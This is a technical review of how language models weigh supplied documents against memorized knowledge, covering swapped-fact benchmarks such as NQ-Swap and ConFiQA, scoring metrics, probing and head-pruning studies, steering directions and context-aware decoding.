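# Making Language Models Follow Supplied Documents over Memorized Knowledge: Steering Compared with Decoding, Prompting and Fine-Tuning

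## Context, memory and how tests tell which one a model follows

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can get a fact from two sources. One is *parametric knowledge*, also called the model's memory, which is stored in the billions of numerical weights set during training. These weights alone are enough for the model to state that Paris is the capital of France. The other is *contextual knowledge*, which comes from the text in the prompt. Usually the two sources agree, or only one contains an answer. When they give different answers to the same question, there is a *knowledge conflict*, and the model's reply normally matches one of them.

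Conflicts matter most in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a search step fetches documents and software places them in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. RAG is meant to supply facts that are newer or more specialised than the model's training, and it fails if the model answers from memory anyway. Engineers have four broad ways to push a model toward the document. They can write instructions into the prompt, train the model further on examples that reward following the text (fine-tuning), compare the model's predictions with and without the document and choose words accordingly (contrastive decoding), or change the model's internal numbers while it runs (activation steering). Some of these methods can also push a model toward memory when the document is unreliable. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by the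 standards of 2026, answering short factual questions in which researchers have altered a single fact.

### One question, two answers

*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the chief executive of Starbucks. Brian Niccol took over from Laxman Narasimhan in September 2024, so a model whose training text stops before then will have learned Narasimhan's name. Suppose a user gives that model an up-to-date passage about Niccol and asks who runs the company. The document's answer is "Brian Niccol", and the memorized answer is "Laxman Narasimhan". Models often give a memorized answer even when the correct passage is in the prompt.

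The document in this example is correct, but supplied documents can be wrong, so two standards of success need separate names. *Context faithfulness* means that the answer agrees with the supplied text, whether or not the text is true, while *factuality* means that it agrees with the facts.

| | Memory right | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Document right | Both sources give the same true answer, so there is no conflict. | The Starbucks case. The document's answer is faithful and factual; the memorized answer is neither. |
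| Document wrong | The document's answer is faithful but false. The memorized answer is unfaithful but true. | Both answers are false, and only the document's is faithful. |

This literature is motivated by the top right cell, where the document is good and the model's memory is stale, but most of its data come from the bottom left. In the standard tests, a researcher plants a false statement in a passage and asks about a fact that the model has probably memorized. These tests are easy to build because the researcher doesn't need to know what has changed since a particular model was trained. But a high score means that the model repeats a planted falsehood. It is reasonable to infer that the model would also accept a true update, but the tests don't show this, because a model may resist an absurd claim for reasons that would not apply to news of a new chief executive.

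### The parts of a transformer

The interventions act on particular parts of the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models share. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that turns up in much of this work. The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. A layer does not replace it; the layer computes something and adds the result on. Anand and colleagues write the step from layer $l$ to the next, at position $i$, in two parts:

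$$x^{(l)}_{M,i} = x^{(l)}_i + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}_h\big(x^{(l)}_{1:i}\big), \qquad x^{(l+1)}_i = x^{(l)}_{M,i} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x^{(l)}_{M,i}\big)$$

The sum runs over the *attention heads*. Each head takes the vectors at positions 1 to $i$, weighs them by relevance, and carries a mix of their information into position $i$. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then processes only the vector at position $i$. The words "Brian Niccol" in a passage can therefore reach the position where the answer begins only through attention. Memorized knowledge is instead stored in the weights of the heads and feed-forward blocks, and any layer can contribute some of it. Because each layer only adds to the stream, an experimenter can also add a vector, for example at layer 13, and the remaining layers process it like any other part of the stream. The simplest kind of activation steering does only this.

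After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and the softmax function converts them into next-token probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the only two candidate tokens are "Brian", with a score of 4, and "Laxman", with a score of 5, their probabilities are about 27% and 73%. Raising the score of "Brian" by 2 swaps the percentages. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Under greedy decoding, which many of these tests use, it always takes the most probable token, so a modest shift at the first token of the answer can change the whole answer. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) therefore concentrates on the vector at the last position of the input.

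### Building a swapped-answer test

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created the template for the standard tests in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They started with Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages that answer them, and used software to pick out the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. In each passage, they replaced every occurrence of the answer with a random answer of the same type from the same collection. For example, one question asks whom the US fought in the First World War. "Taiwan" replaces the original answer, "Germany", so the passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Later researchers call this data NQ-Swap.

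Longpre and colleagues graded samples of 80 to 100 passages by hand. They judged 84% of the swapped passages fluent, against 98% of the untouched ones. When graders marked the words that answered the question, they chose the new answer in 82% of swapped passages and the original answer in 91% of untouched ones. So a perfectly faithful reader would not score 100% on this test. They also built other variants, including one that swaps in an answer of the wrong type, such as replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations as the guardian of the gates of heaven.

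MacNoise, which Hong and colleagues released in 2024, has the same structure but uses machine-generated conflicting passages. Zhao and colleagues describe each item in either set as having five parts: the question, the memorized answer, a passage that supports that answer, a passage that conflicts with it, and the conflicting answer.

ConFiQA, introduced in *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), is more elaborate. The researchers collected 30,295 facts about 5,042 entities from Wikidata, a public database, choosing entities with heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would remember them well. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a description containing the true statement, and the researchers then replaced the true value with a false one of the same type. They started with the true version because a passage generated around a false fact may ignore or contradict it. The benchmark has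 three parts of 6,000 questions each. In the single-hop part, QA, the passage contains one false fact and the question asks for it directly. In the multi-hop part, MR, the question links two, three or four facts, one of them false. In the multiple-counterfactual part, MC, all the linked facts are false.

In one MC item, the question is who is head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, the England footballer, holds citizenship. According to the passage, Moore is a US citizen and the US head of state is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. The faithful answer is Komšić and the memorized one is Charles III. A model could also combine the citizenship from the passage with the president it memorized and answer Joe Biden.

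The fourth common benchmark, FaithEval (Ming and colleagues, 2024), has 4,992 question-and-passage pairs of three kinds, by the count in *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests. In the first kind, the passage lacks the needed fact and the right response is "unknown". For example, *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, describes a question about whether more people drove alone or shared a car in 2009, paired with a passage that gives 2009 figures for driving alone but only 2015 figures for sharing a car. In the second kind, two documents disagree and the model should report the disagreement. In the third, the counterfactual kind, the passage contradicts common sense or established fact and the expected answer follows the passage. Only this kind tests conflicts between a document and memory, so an overall FaithEval score does not measure how often a model follows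 the document in such conflicts. The counterfactual items correspond to questions in the ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) uses that link to recover the true answer for each.

All of these tests need the model to know the true answer. Otherwise there is no conflict, and the model can follow the passage without overriding anything it has memorized. Bi and colleagues relied on their entities being famous. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the untouched passage, but the model could have read the answer there. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* uses a stricter procedure, which puts each question to the model five times with no conflicting evidence and keeps only the items that pass. Lai and Huang (2026) use fewer queries in *FutureBench*, asking each question once without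 a passage and classifying it as known or unknown for each model separately.

### Scoring the answers

Each answer goes into one of three bins: the document's (substitute) answer, the memorized (original) answer, or something else. Write $p_s$ for the share of substitute answers and $p_o$ for the share of original ones. Longpre and colleagues combined them into the *memorization ratio*:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

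Suppose a model gives the document's answer 48 times out of 100, the memorized answer 32 times, and something else 20 times. Then $p_s = 0.48$, $p_o = 0.32$, and $M_R = 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40$. This ratio leaves out the 20 other answers, so a model that gives the document's answer 6 times, the memorized answer 4 times and nonsense 90 times also gets 0.40. The ratio therefore means little without $p_s$, and the share of other answers is often large. On ConFiQA's single-hop part, Anand and colleagues measured $p_s$ at 35.27% and $p_o$ at 32.33% for unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a ratio of 47.83%, with nearly a third of the answers matching neither the document nor the memorized answer.

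The matching rule determines which answers fall in the third bin. Under *exact match*, the whole answer must equal the expected string once case and punctuation are normalized, so Longpre and colleagues had to count "the astros" as wrong when the original answer was "the Houston Astros". Of 40 other answers they read from the ordinary swap test, close to half were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, one model said that "El Pollo Loco" means "the oiled bird".

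Exact match suits models that answer in a word or two. Zhao and colleagues put three worked examples in the prompt to get answers of that form. Chat models answer in sentences, and GPT-4o scored 0.0% by exact match on the single-hop part of ConFiQA. It is more useful to check whether the expected string appears anywhere in the response, but this can give credit to a response that rejects the document's answer. Asked who wrote the score of *Titanic* and given a passage that credits John Williams, Llama-3.1-8B replied that it was James Horner, not John Williams, as mentioned in the context. Bi and colleagues therefore don't count a response as following the document if it negates the document's answer or also contains the original one.

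Some responses state both the supplied and the memorized value and object to the source, which makes them hard to classify. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found no such responses from models below 7 billion parameters and one at 7 billion, but they made up a quarter of the records for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A simple string-matching rule discards them, although noticing that a source looks wrong is arguably the best available behaviour. Models may also decline to answer. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 39 open models on questions partly derived from ConFiQA. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly abstained on 3.8% of questions when the passage was true and 18.5% when it was counterfactual. For the newer Qwen3.6-27B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the rates were 6.6% and 12.9%.

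### How often unmodified models ignore the document

Published estimates of how often models choose a memorized answer over the document's vary widely. ConflictBank, a benchmark that Su and colleagues released in 2024, is usually cited for the low end. Zhao and colleagues report that most models tested on it chose the memorized answer in fewer than 10% of cases. Their own measurements were higher, with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B giving the memorized answer 17% to 27% of the time on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. Anand and colleagues got 22.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap. On ConFiQA, the same model gave the memorized answer 32% of the time and the document's answer only 35%, although the prompt told it to answer according to the given context. When the question required reasoning through several false facts, it gave the document's answer 12% of the time.

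The choice of test therefore accounts for a good part of the spread in results. Llama-3.1-8B gave the document's answer 55.5% of the time on NQ-Swap, twenty points more than on ConFiQA in the same study. The prompt and the exact model version matter about as much. Bi and colleagues found that Mistral-7B followed the document on 39.3% of single-hop ConFiQA questions, while Anand and colleagues found 58.9% using the next version of the model and their own prompt.

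How a model is trained to read documents also affects how often it answers from memory. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models on one retrieved passage per question. These models gave the memorized answer up to 20% of the time when trained on Natural Questions and up to 75% when trained on a set of news questions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) describes a reader trained on several passages per question, whose memorization ratio stayed under 3.6% on Natural Questions.

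Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, proposes that much of the disagreement comes from the quality of the false passage. Swapping one name leaves the rest of the text consistent with the old answer, and a model can detect the mismatch. A fluent fabrication written from scratch has no such mismatch. ConFiQA fits this account, since one of its passages calls the basketball player Kyle Korver a center and goes on to praise his long-range shooting, which is a guard's skill. To test the account on newer models, he put a single flat false sentence in front of each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When he had each model state its own answer before showing it the same sentence, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence only about 85% of the time. In that second set-up,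 all five models he tried kept their own answers more often for famous facts than for obscure ones. This is a single-author preprint, and its false sentences are about as simple as a document can be. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found something similar in smaller open models. They told Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to use the document even against their own knowledge, and gave them sentences such as "The capital of France is Tokyo". The models gave the document's answer in at least 92% of runs.

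Coherence cannot be the whole explanation. The false passages in *FutureBench* are nearly all fluent inventions in the style of news reports, yet GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer in only 42.7% of questions about events from before its training cutoff, compared with 92.0% for later events. The obvious difference is that the model often had a memory of the earlier events to set against the passage. Lai and Huang had also told the models to use both sources and settle conflicts with the answer they believed correct. Without a passage, models got between 1.3% and 10% of the later questions right, so most of those questions involve no conflict. Averaging the two groups would have suggested a moderate willingness to follow documents, which does not describe either group.

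| Study | Model | Test | Gave the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | GPT-4o | ConFiQA, single-hop | 12.1% |
| Bi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | ConFiQA, single-hop | 35.8% |
| Anand and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | ConFiQA, single-hop | 35.3% |
| Anand and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | ConFiQA, single-hop | 47.3% |
| Anand and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 55.5% |
| Lai and Huang | GPT-5.1 | Fluent false passage, event before cutoff | 42.7% |
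| Lai and Huang | GPT-5.1 | Fluent false passage, event after cutoff | 92.0% |
| Jeripity Venkata | GPT-5.5 | One false sentence | 98.4% |
| Jeripity Venkata | GPT-5.5 | One false sentence, after stating its own answer | 84.0% |

These rows show no consistent decline in document-following as models get larger or newer, although two groups of researchers have reported one. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorization ratio of their T5 models rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, on questions close to the training data. Bi and colleagues concluded that faithfulness tends to fall as models grow larger and more refined, and GPT-4o was the least faithful of the eight they tested. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama follows the document more often than the 8-billion-parameter version, and the commercial models of 2026 accept a single false sentence almost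 every time. Nobody appears to have published NQ-Swap or ConFiQA rates for those newest models, so the jump from GPT-4o's 12.1% to GPT-5.5's 98.4% compares two tests at least as much as two models.

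## What measurements inside the model show about the choice

A model's answers show which source it followed but not how it came to follow that source, so several groups have examined the model's activations. Some only read the activations and check whether they differ between prompts or predict the answer, which establishes a correlation. Others change some of the activations and check whether the answer changes too, which shows a cause. But an edit can push a model into a state that ordinary prompts never produce, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model relies on the edited part when it runs unedited.

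### Probes that detect a conflict

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, asked whether a conflict leaves a readable trace. They gave Llama-3-8B each NQ-Swap question twice, once with a passage that supports the memorized answer and once with a passage that contradicts it. At every layer they took the vector at the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces the first token of its answer. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two kinds of prompt apart:

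$$P(\text{conflict} \mid x) = \sigma(x \cdot w)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a learned list of weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier of this kind, trained on the activations of a frozen model.

The probe did no better than chance in the early layers. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32, and then declined slightly. The signal was also clearest in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A second probe, used only on prompts with a conflict, predicted which of the two answers the model would give. Its accuracy rose until layer 16, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model registers the conflict before it selects a source. They also found that between roughly layers 20 and 30, the residual stream was more skewed when the model went on to use the document, meaning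 that a few entries of the vector were much larger than the rest.

These results are correlational. A probe with 90% accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the model's activations can extract the information, but not that any later layer uses it. The probe may also be detecting something other than conflict with memory. Longpre and colleagues' graders found that the swapped passages read less fluently, and a model could notice that a name sits oddly in its sentence without knowing the true answer. Testing the probe on swapped passages about facts the model never learned would separate these two explanations. The order of the peaks is also weak evidence, because a probe does best at the layer where the information is easiest to extract, which may not be where the model computed it.

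Editing experiments give somewhat stronger evidence for the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a few active features) to edit one layer at a time, and found that they could most effectively change which source the model used by editing the same middle layers where the probes worked best. Editing layer 15 of Llama-3-8B to favour memory immediately made the conflict probe worse, and editing it to favour the document made the probe better. These results show that an edit in the middle layers can cause a switch, but not that the conflict signal drives the choice, since the same edit may alter both the signal and the answer.

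### Memory heads and context heads

Attention heads carry information from the passage to the position where the answer begins, so they are a natural place to look for the choice between passage and memory. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied them with a simple conflict. For example, a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France. The study kept only countries whose capital the model knew. Most of the analysis used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads.

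Researchers gave the model passages that stated a false capital for a country, such as Rome for France. They first disabled parts of the network and measured the effect on the answer. The last token first received information about the question. In the middle to late layers, it then drew on the country name and the capital in the passage. When the model was answering from memory, cutting its attention to the false capital made the memorized answer more likely, while cutting its attention to the country name in the passage made that answer less likely. The word "France" in the passage can therefore help the model recall Paris, even when the passage says the capital is Rome.

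Jin and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. Those that favour the memorized answer they called *memory heads*, and those that favour the document's answer *context heads*. Their method, PH3, scores each head by a technique called path patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "Rome", and record the outputs again.
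3. Run the original prompt once more with every head fixed at its original output, except for one head, which gets its output from the corrupted prompt.

If the preference for Rome over Paris falls sharply in step 3, the head was helping to carry "Rome" to the answer. A similar procedure scores the memory heads. PH3 doesn't change the model's weights. It makes the model follow the document by setting the outputs of the highest-scoring memory heads to zero, and makes it rely on memory by doing the same to the context heads.

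Averaged over eight models of up to 13 billion parameters, pruning heads to favor memorized answers raised the share of those answers on the capitals test from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning heads to favor the document raised the share of document answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. These changes are causal evidence that the heads influence the choice. Pruning the same heads also had some effect on other kinds of fact. In GPT-2 XL, pruning the heads found with capitals raised the share of memorized answers about official languages from 42% to 74%, but only from 37% to 51% on a test about countries. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions, and say they did not measure how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

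### The same head can support either source

PH3 assumes that a head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by varying the conflict. They asked Gemma, a small Google model, about capitals with no conflict, with one false sentence, and with a coherent paragraph of invented evidence for the false answer. Silencing almost any component made the memorized answer less likely with no conflict and more likely with the false paragraph. With one false sentence, the effects were mixed. Only six of the 26 attention blocks made the memorized answer more likely in all three cases when silenced.

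Individual heads also reversed. The table gives the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points, after silencing one of four influential heads.

| Silenced head | Document's answer, one false sentence | Document's answer, coherent false paragraph | Memorized answer, one false sentence | Memorized answer, coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
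| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

Silencing head 3 of layer 9 helped the document's answer when the document was a single false sentence, but hurt it when the document was a coherent paragraph. Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that one head contributes to both and its input determines which contribution dominates. They also found that helpful edits can partly cancel out. With a coherent false paragraph, the memorized answer had a probability of 0.03 before any heads were silenced. Silencing the best head raised it to 0.12 and silencing the best three raised it to 0.24, but silencing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

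A toy model shows how this can happen. It has two layers with one head each, and it must do two tasks: recall a fact about a subject, and copy whatever token followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. A prompt that contains both a subject and an earlier trigger produces a conflict. Li and colleagues show that the model answers from memory when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and copies from the prompt otherwise. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the second head attends to the copyable token and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes out the copied token and the remembered fact. All four numbers belong to one head, so there is no separate memory head to remove. The proof that ordinary training produces such a head relies on simplifications, including a first layer that has already learned its job.

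The toy model also shows how pruning can fail. When the model copies from the prompt, both heads look like context heads. But once the first is pruned, the second can no longer find the token to copy and starts to recall the memorized fact. PH3 would prune the second head anyway, which would remove the memorized answer too.

JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), Li and colleagues' method, deals with both problems. It first tests each head on four examples covering several kinds of conflict and keeps about five that push in the desired direction, or at least do no harm, in every kind. Then it runs the model twice on each prompt. It saves the chosen heads' outputs from an unedited first run, then adds scaled copies of them in the second run, with a negative scale to subtract them. In the toy model, this removes what the second head originally copied but leaves the fact it now recalls intact.

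On Llama-2-7B, PH3 and JuICE restored the memorized answer about equally well against one false sentence, at 82.0% and 82.5%. Against coherent paragraphs, PH3 fell to 54.5% while JuICE stayed at 83.0%. Reversal of roles is probably not the only reason for PH3's drop. Against coherent paragraphs, PH3 still scored 90.2% on capitals, the kind of fact used to find its heads, but only 12.1% on company headquarters. Its heads seem to be specific to a kind of fact as well as to a kind of passage. The pruning results are still causal evidence for the prompts that Jin and colleagues used, but they no longer support the idea that each source has a fixed set of heads. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) raises the same doubt about earlier work by Yu and colleagues, who had also identified heads that promote one source or the other.

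### Neurons that respond to the passage

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, looked instead at neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward blocks. They recorded each neuron's activation with the question alone and then with the passage added. With the passage in the prompt, they moved the activation from the first value to the second in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the passage's answer responded at each step. This calculation, called integrated gradients, scores how much the passage affects the answer through that neuron. They selected the neurons that scored highly across many examples and multiplied their weights by a constant.

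The clearest result comes from MemoTrap, a set of proverbs that the model must finish with an unusual word. One instruction asks for a quote ending in "returned" and supplies "Long absent, soon", which normally ends in "forgotten". Llama-2-7B complied 24.5% of the time before the edit and 56.1% after it. Gemma-2B rose only from 23.2% to 24.7%, and Llama-3-8B gained under three points on multiple-choice questions with false explanations. The edit does cause more compliance in some models. But finishing a proverb with an unusual word is quite different from accepting a document's fact over a remembered one, and the results are weaker on the multiple-choice questions, which are closer to that task.

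### One direction that flips the answer

Even if no head or neuron is specific to one source, the choice might still have a simple form in the residual stream, to which all heads and neurons add. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a form in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* by stating the choice in the prompt. Each question comes with a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is London", and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The right answer is Paris if the instruction is to ignore the context and London if it is to listen only to it, and an item counts as correct only if the model gets both right. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 such examples, after which it got about 90% to 95% of items correct.

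They then ran the trained model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in both directions. The document's answer became probable only after layer 24, however. Minder and colleagues infer that layers 12 to 16 encode which source to use and that later layers retrieve the corresponding answer. This causal evidence agrees reasonably well with the correlational evidence from Zhao and colleagues' probe, which best predicted the source at layer 16 of the closely related Llama-3-8B.

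To isolate the signal, they searched for a single direction, a vector $u$ of length 1, in the residual stream after layer 16. They adjusted $u$ until swapping only the part of the activation that lies along it, between prompts with opposite instructions, flipped the answer. Having found it, they could drop the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u$$

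The first term removes the component of the activation $h$ along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The second adds a chosen amount $c$ along $u$. The experiments used $c = 6$ to make the model follow the document and $c = -6$ to make it answer from memory. With no instruction in the prompt, the first value should produce "London" and the second "Paris".

This edit gave both correct answers on 83% of items, compared with 95% when the trained model received written instructions. Using the same direction in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been trained on the task, got 73% of pairs right, well above that model's score with written instructions. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, the edit scored 0% without worked examples but did very well with ten. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B. Across the versions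 of Llama, models with a wider gap between the natural values for the two instructions did the task better, with a correlation of 0.908.

This shows that one number in one layer can control whether the model answers from the context or from memory. It is weaker evidence about how the model chooses when the prompt doesn't specify a source. The natural values that Minder and colleagues compared come from prompts with explicit instructions, and in the test without instructions they set the value themselves. The edit also worked best when the model could copy the answer directly. If the context said that 5 + 1 = 8 and the question asked for (5 + 1)/2, the models had more trouble producing 4, the answer that follows from the context.

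### Whether the unedited model uses such a direction

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) addressed this gap in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* They left the choice to the model and varied only how credible a false claim sounded. For example, they described the grass as "definitely purple" in one prompt and attributed the same claim to "an unverified rumor" in its pair. The model then completed "The grass is", and they compared its scores for twelve colours. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of the credible versions and 14% of the doubtful ones.

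They estimated a direction for credibility from prompts in which the claim was true, by subtracting the average activation for doubtful wording from the average for credible wording. They used true claims because a direction taken from conflicts might reflect the chosen answer instead of the claim's credibility. Adding the direction at one layer raised agreement with doubtful claims from 14% to 76%. However, this required a change four times the average natural difference, and such exaggerated states make edits hard to interpret.

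They therefore ran a second test with natural values only. For each matched pair of prompts they measured how far each activation lay along the direction and exchanged the two values, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. They repeated the exchange at eight layers, every second one from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama and from 12 to 26 in OLMo, and measured the result as

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

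where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of answers that follow the claim with credible and doubtful wording, and the arrows mark prompts that received the other's value. The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random directions closed almost none of it. These figures look larger than they are. The formula adds the effects of two exchanges, so a direction that carried the whole influence of credibility would score 200%. On average each exchange moved the answers 34%, 28% and 15% of the way. For Qwen the effect was 18 times that of the best control direction drawn from ordinary variation in the activations. The margins for Llama and OLMo were 2.9 and 2.2 times, and another kind of control nearly matched the direction in both.

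So an unedited model does use this direction, but most of credibility's influence comes through something else. In a separate test on new colour facts, adding a second direction at each layer raised the effect of the exchange in Qwen from 33% to 69% of the way, and using four directions raised it to 84%. But when Shih and colleagues derived pairs of directions from shuffled credibility labels, the pairs did at least as well as the original two in all 99 attempts. The extra directions therefore affect which source the model follows but don't represent credibility in particular.

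The directions also transferred poorly between the colour task and a second task, which asked what objects are made of. On the materials task, colour directions closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for directions estimated on materials. On the colour task, material directions closed 21.4% of the gap, compared with 73.6% for colour directions. Transferring the values worked better. Shih and colleagues closed 68.4% of the gap by measuring values on colour prompts and inserting them along the material directions. The average value for credible or doubtful prompts worked about as well as a value from any individual prompt, which suggests that the transferred values carried little more information than "high" or "low".

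Shih and colleagues estimated a direction from facts about US states and applied it to facts about countries, then did the reverse. In both cases the direction separated credible from doubtful wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random credible prompt above a random doubtful one) of at least 0.995. Yet exchanging values along it at any one of the 28 layers barely changed the answers, with a maximum effect of 0.014 in one case and 0.038 in the other. A probe can therefore detect credible wording almost perfectly from a direction that has little effect on the choice when edited at a single layer. The colour experiment edited eight layers, and the researchers leave open whether repeated edits would have worked here.

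These findings seem to conflict with Minder and colleagues' proposal that one direction is fundamental to the choice, and with their result that this direction also worked on multi-hop questions and arithmetic. The two groups may have found different things, since an instruction to ignore the context tells the model which source to use, while the word "rumor" only gives it a reason to doubt one. Minder and colleagues also learned their direction from 23 kinds of fact, which would make a general direction more likely, whereas Shih and colleagues estimated theirs from colours or materials alone. Nobody has yet exchanged natural values along both directions on the same prompts, which would be the obvious test.

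### Rotation or dilution

A related dispute concerns what a conflicting document does to the activation as a whole. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) set out two possible mechanisms for why the correct answer's score decays when the context contradicts it. Both depend on RMSNorm, which many transformers apply just before computing the scores to rescale the activation vector to a standard size.

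Under the dilution hypothesis, the conflict makes the vector much longer. Rescaling then shrinks everything in it, including the part that points toward the correct answer. The sign of this would be a ratio of old length to new length,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert x_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

well below 1. Under the alternative, which they call orthogonal interference, the conflict adds a vector roughly at right angles to the direction of the correct answer. The cosine between the two would be near 0, whereas a vector that directly suppressed the correct answer would give a cosine near −1. In that case the conflict turns the activation toward a competing answer without erasing the original one.

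Zhang and Lin favour rotation, according to *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), arguing that conflicts "may involve angular displacement" and not simply dilution. If they are right, the memorized answer remains inside a model that gives the document's answer, which would help to explain why edits can recover it. JuICE's results fit this picture, since it recovered the memorized answer in most cases even after a coherent false paragraph had reduced accuracy to nearly zero. However, the lengths and angles of activations, like a probe's accuracy, don't show that rotation causes the change of answer. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* uses the angle to choose where to steer the model, picking the layer where the average activations for a question with and without a conflicting passage are furthest apart in angle.

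## Contrastive decoding, its formula and its tests

Editing heads or adding directions requires access to a network's layers and some idea of which ones to change. Contrastive decoding changes only the next-token probabilities, not the activations. It runs the model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without, and compares the two predictions before choosing each token. The run without the document shows what the model would answer from memory. If a name is unlikely in that run but much likelier in the other, the document caused the increase.

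### Amplifying what the document changed

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which the other methods in this section build on. CAD adapts an earlier technique that contrasts a large model with a small one to bring out information that only the large one has learned, but it contrasts a single model's predictions with and without the supplied document.

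Write $p_{\text{context}}(y)$ for the probability of the next token $y$ given the document, the question and the answer so far, and $p_{\text{prior}}(y)$ for the same probability without the document. CAD's new probability is

$$\tilde{p}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{context}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{context}}(y)}{p_{\text{prior}}(y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

The fraction is above 1 for tokens that the document made more likely and below 1 for tokens that it made less likely. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the document and the token, a standard measure of how strongly the two are associated. $\alpha$ sets how strongly the fraction affects the probabilities, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. The products no longer add up to 1, so the software divides each by their total.

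Taking logarithms gives $(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{context}}(y) - \alpha \log p_{\text{prior}}(y)$, plus a constant. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token, and the softmax function ignores such numbers. CAD therefore amounts to one subtraction between two lists of logits:

$$\tilde{p}(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{context}}(y) - \alpha\,z_{\text{prior}}(y)\big]$$

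In an example from Shi and colleagues, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA, whose training data was older, still answers that the country has won two. Suppose for illustration that "Three" and "Two" are the only candidates, and that the document raises the probability of "Three" from 0.05 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding still picks "Two", at 0.60. With $\alpha = 1$, CAD multiplies the 0.40 by 0.40/0.05, which gives 3.2, and the 0.60 by 0.60/0.95, which gives about 0.38. Dividing by their total, 3.58, gives "Three" a probability of 0.89.

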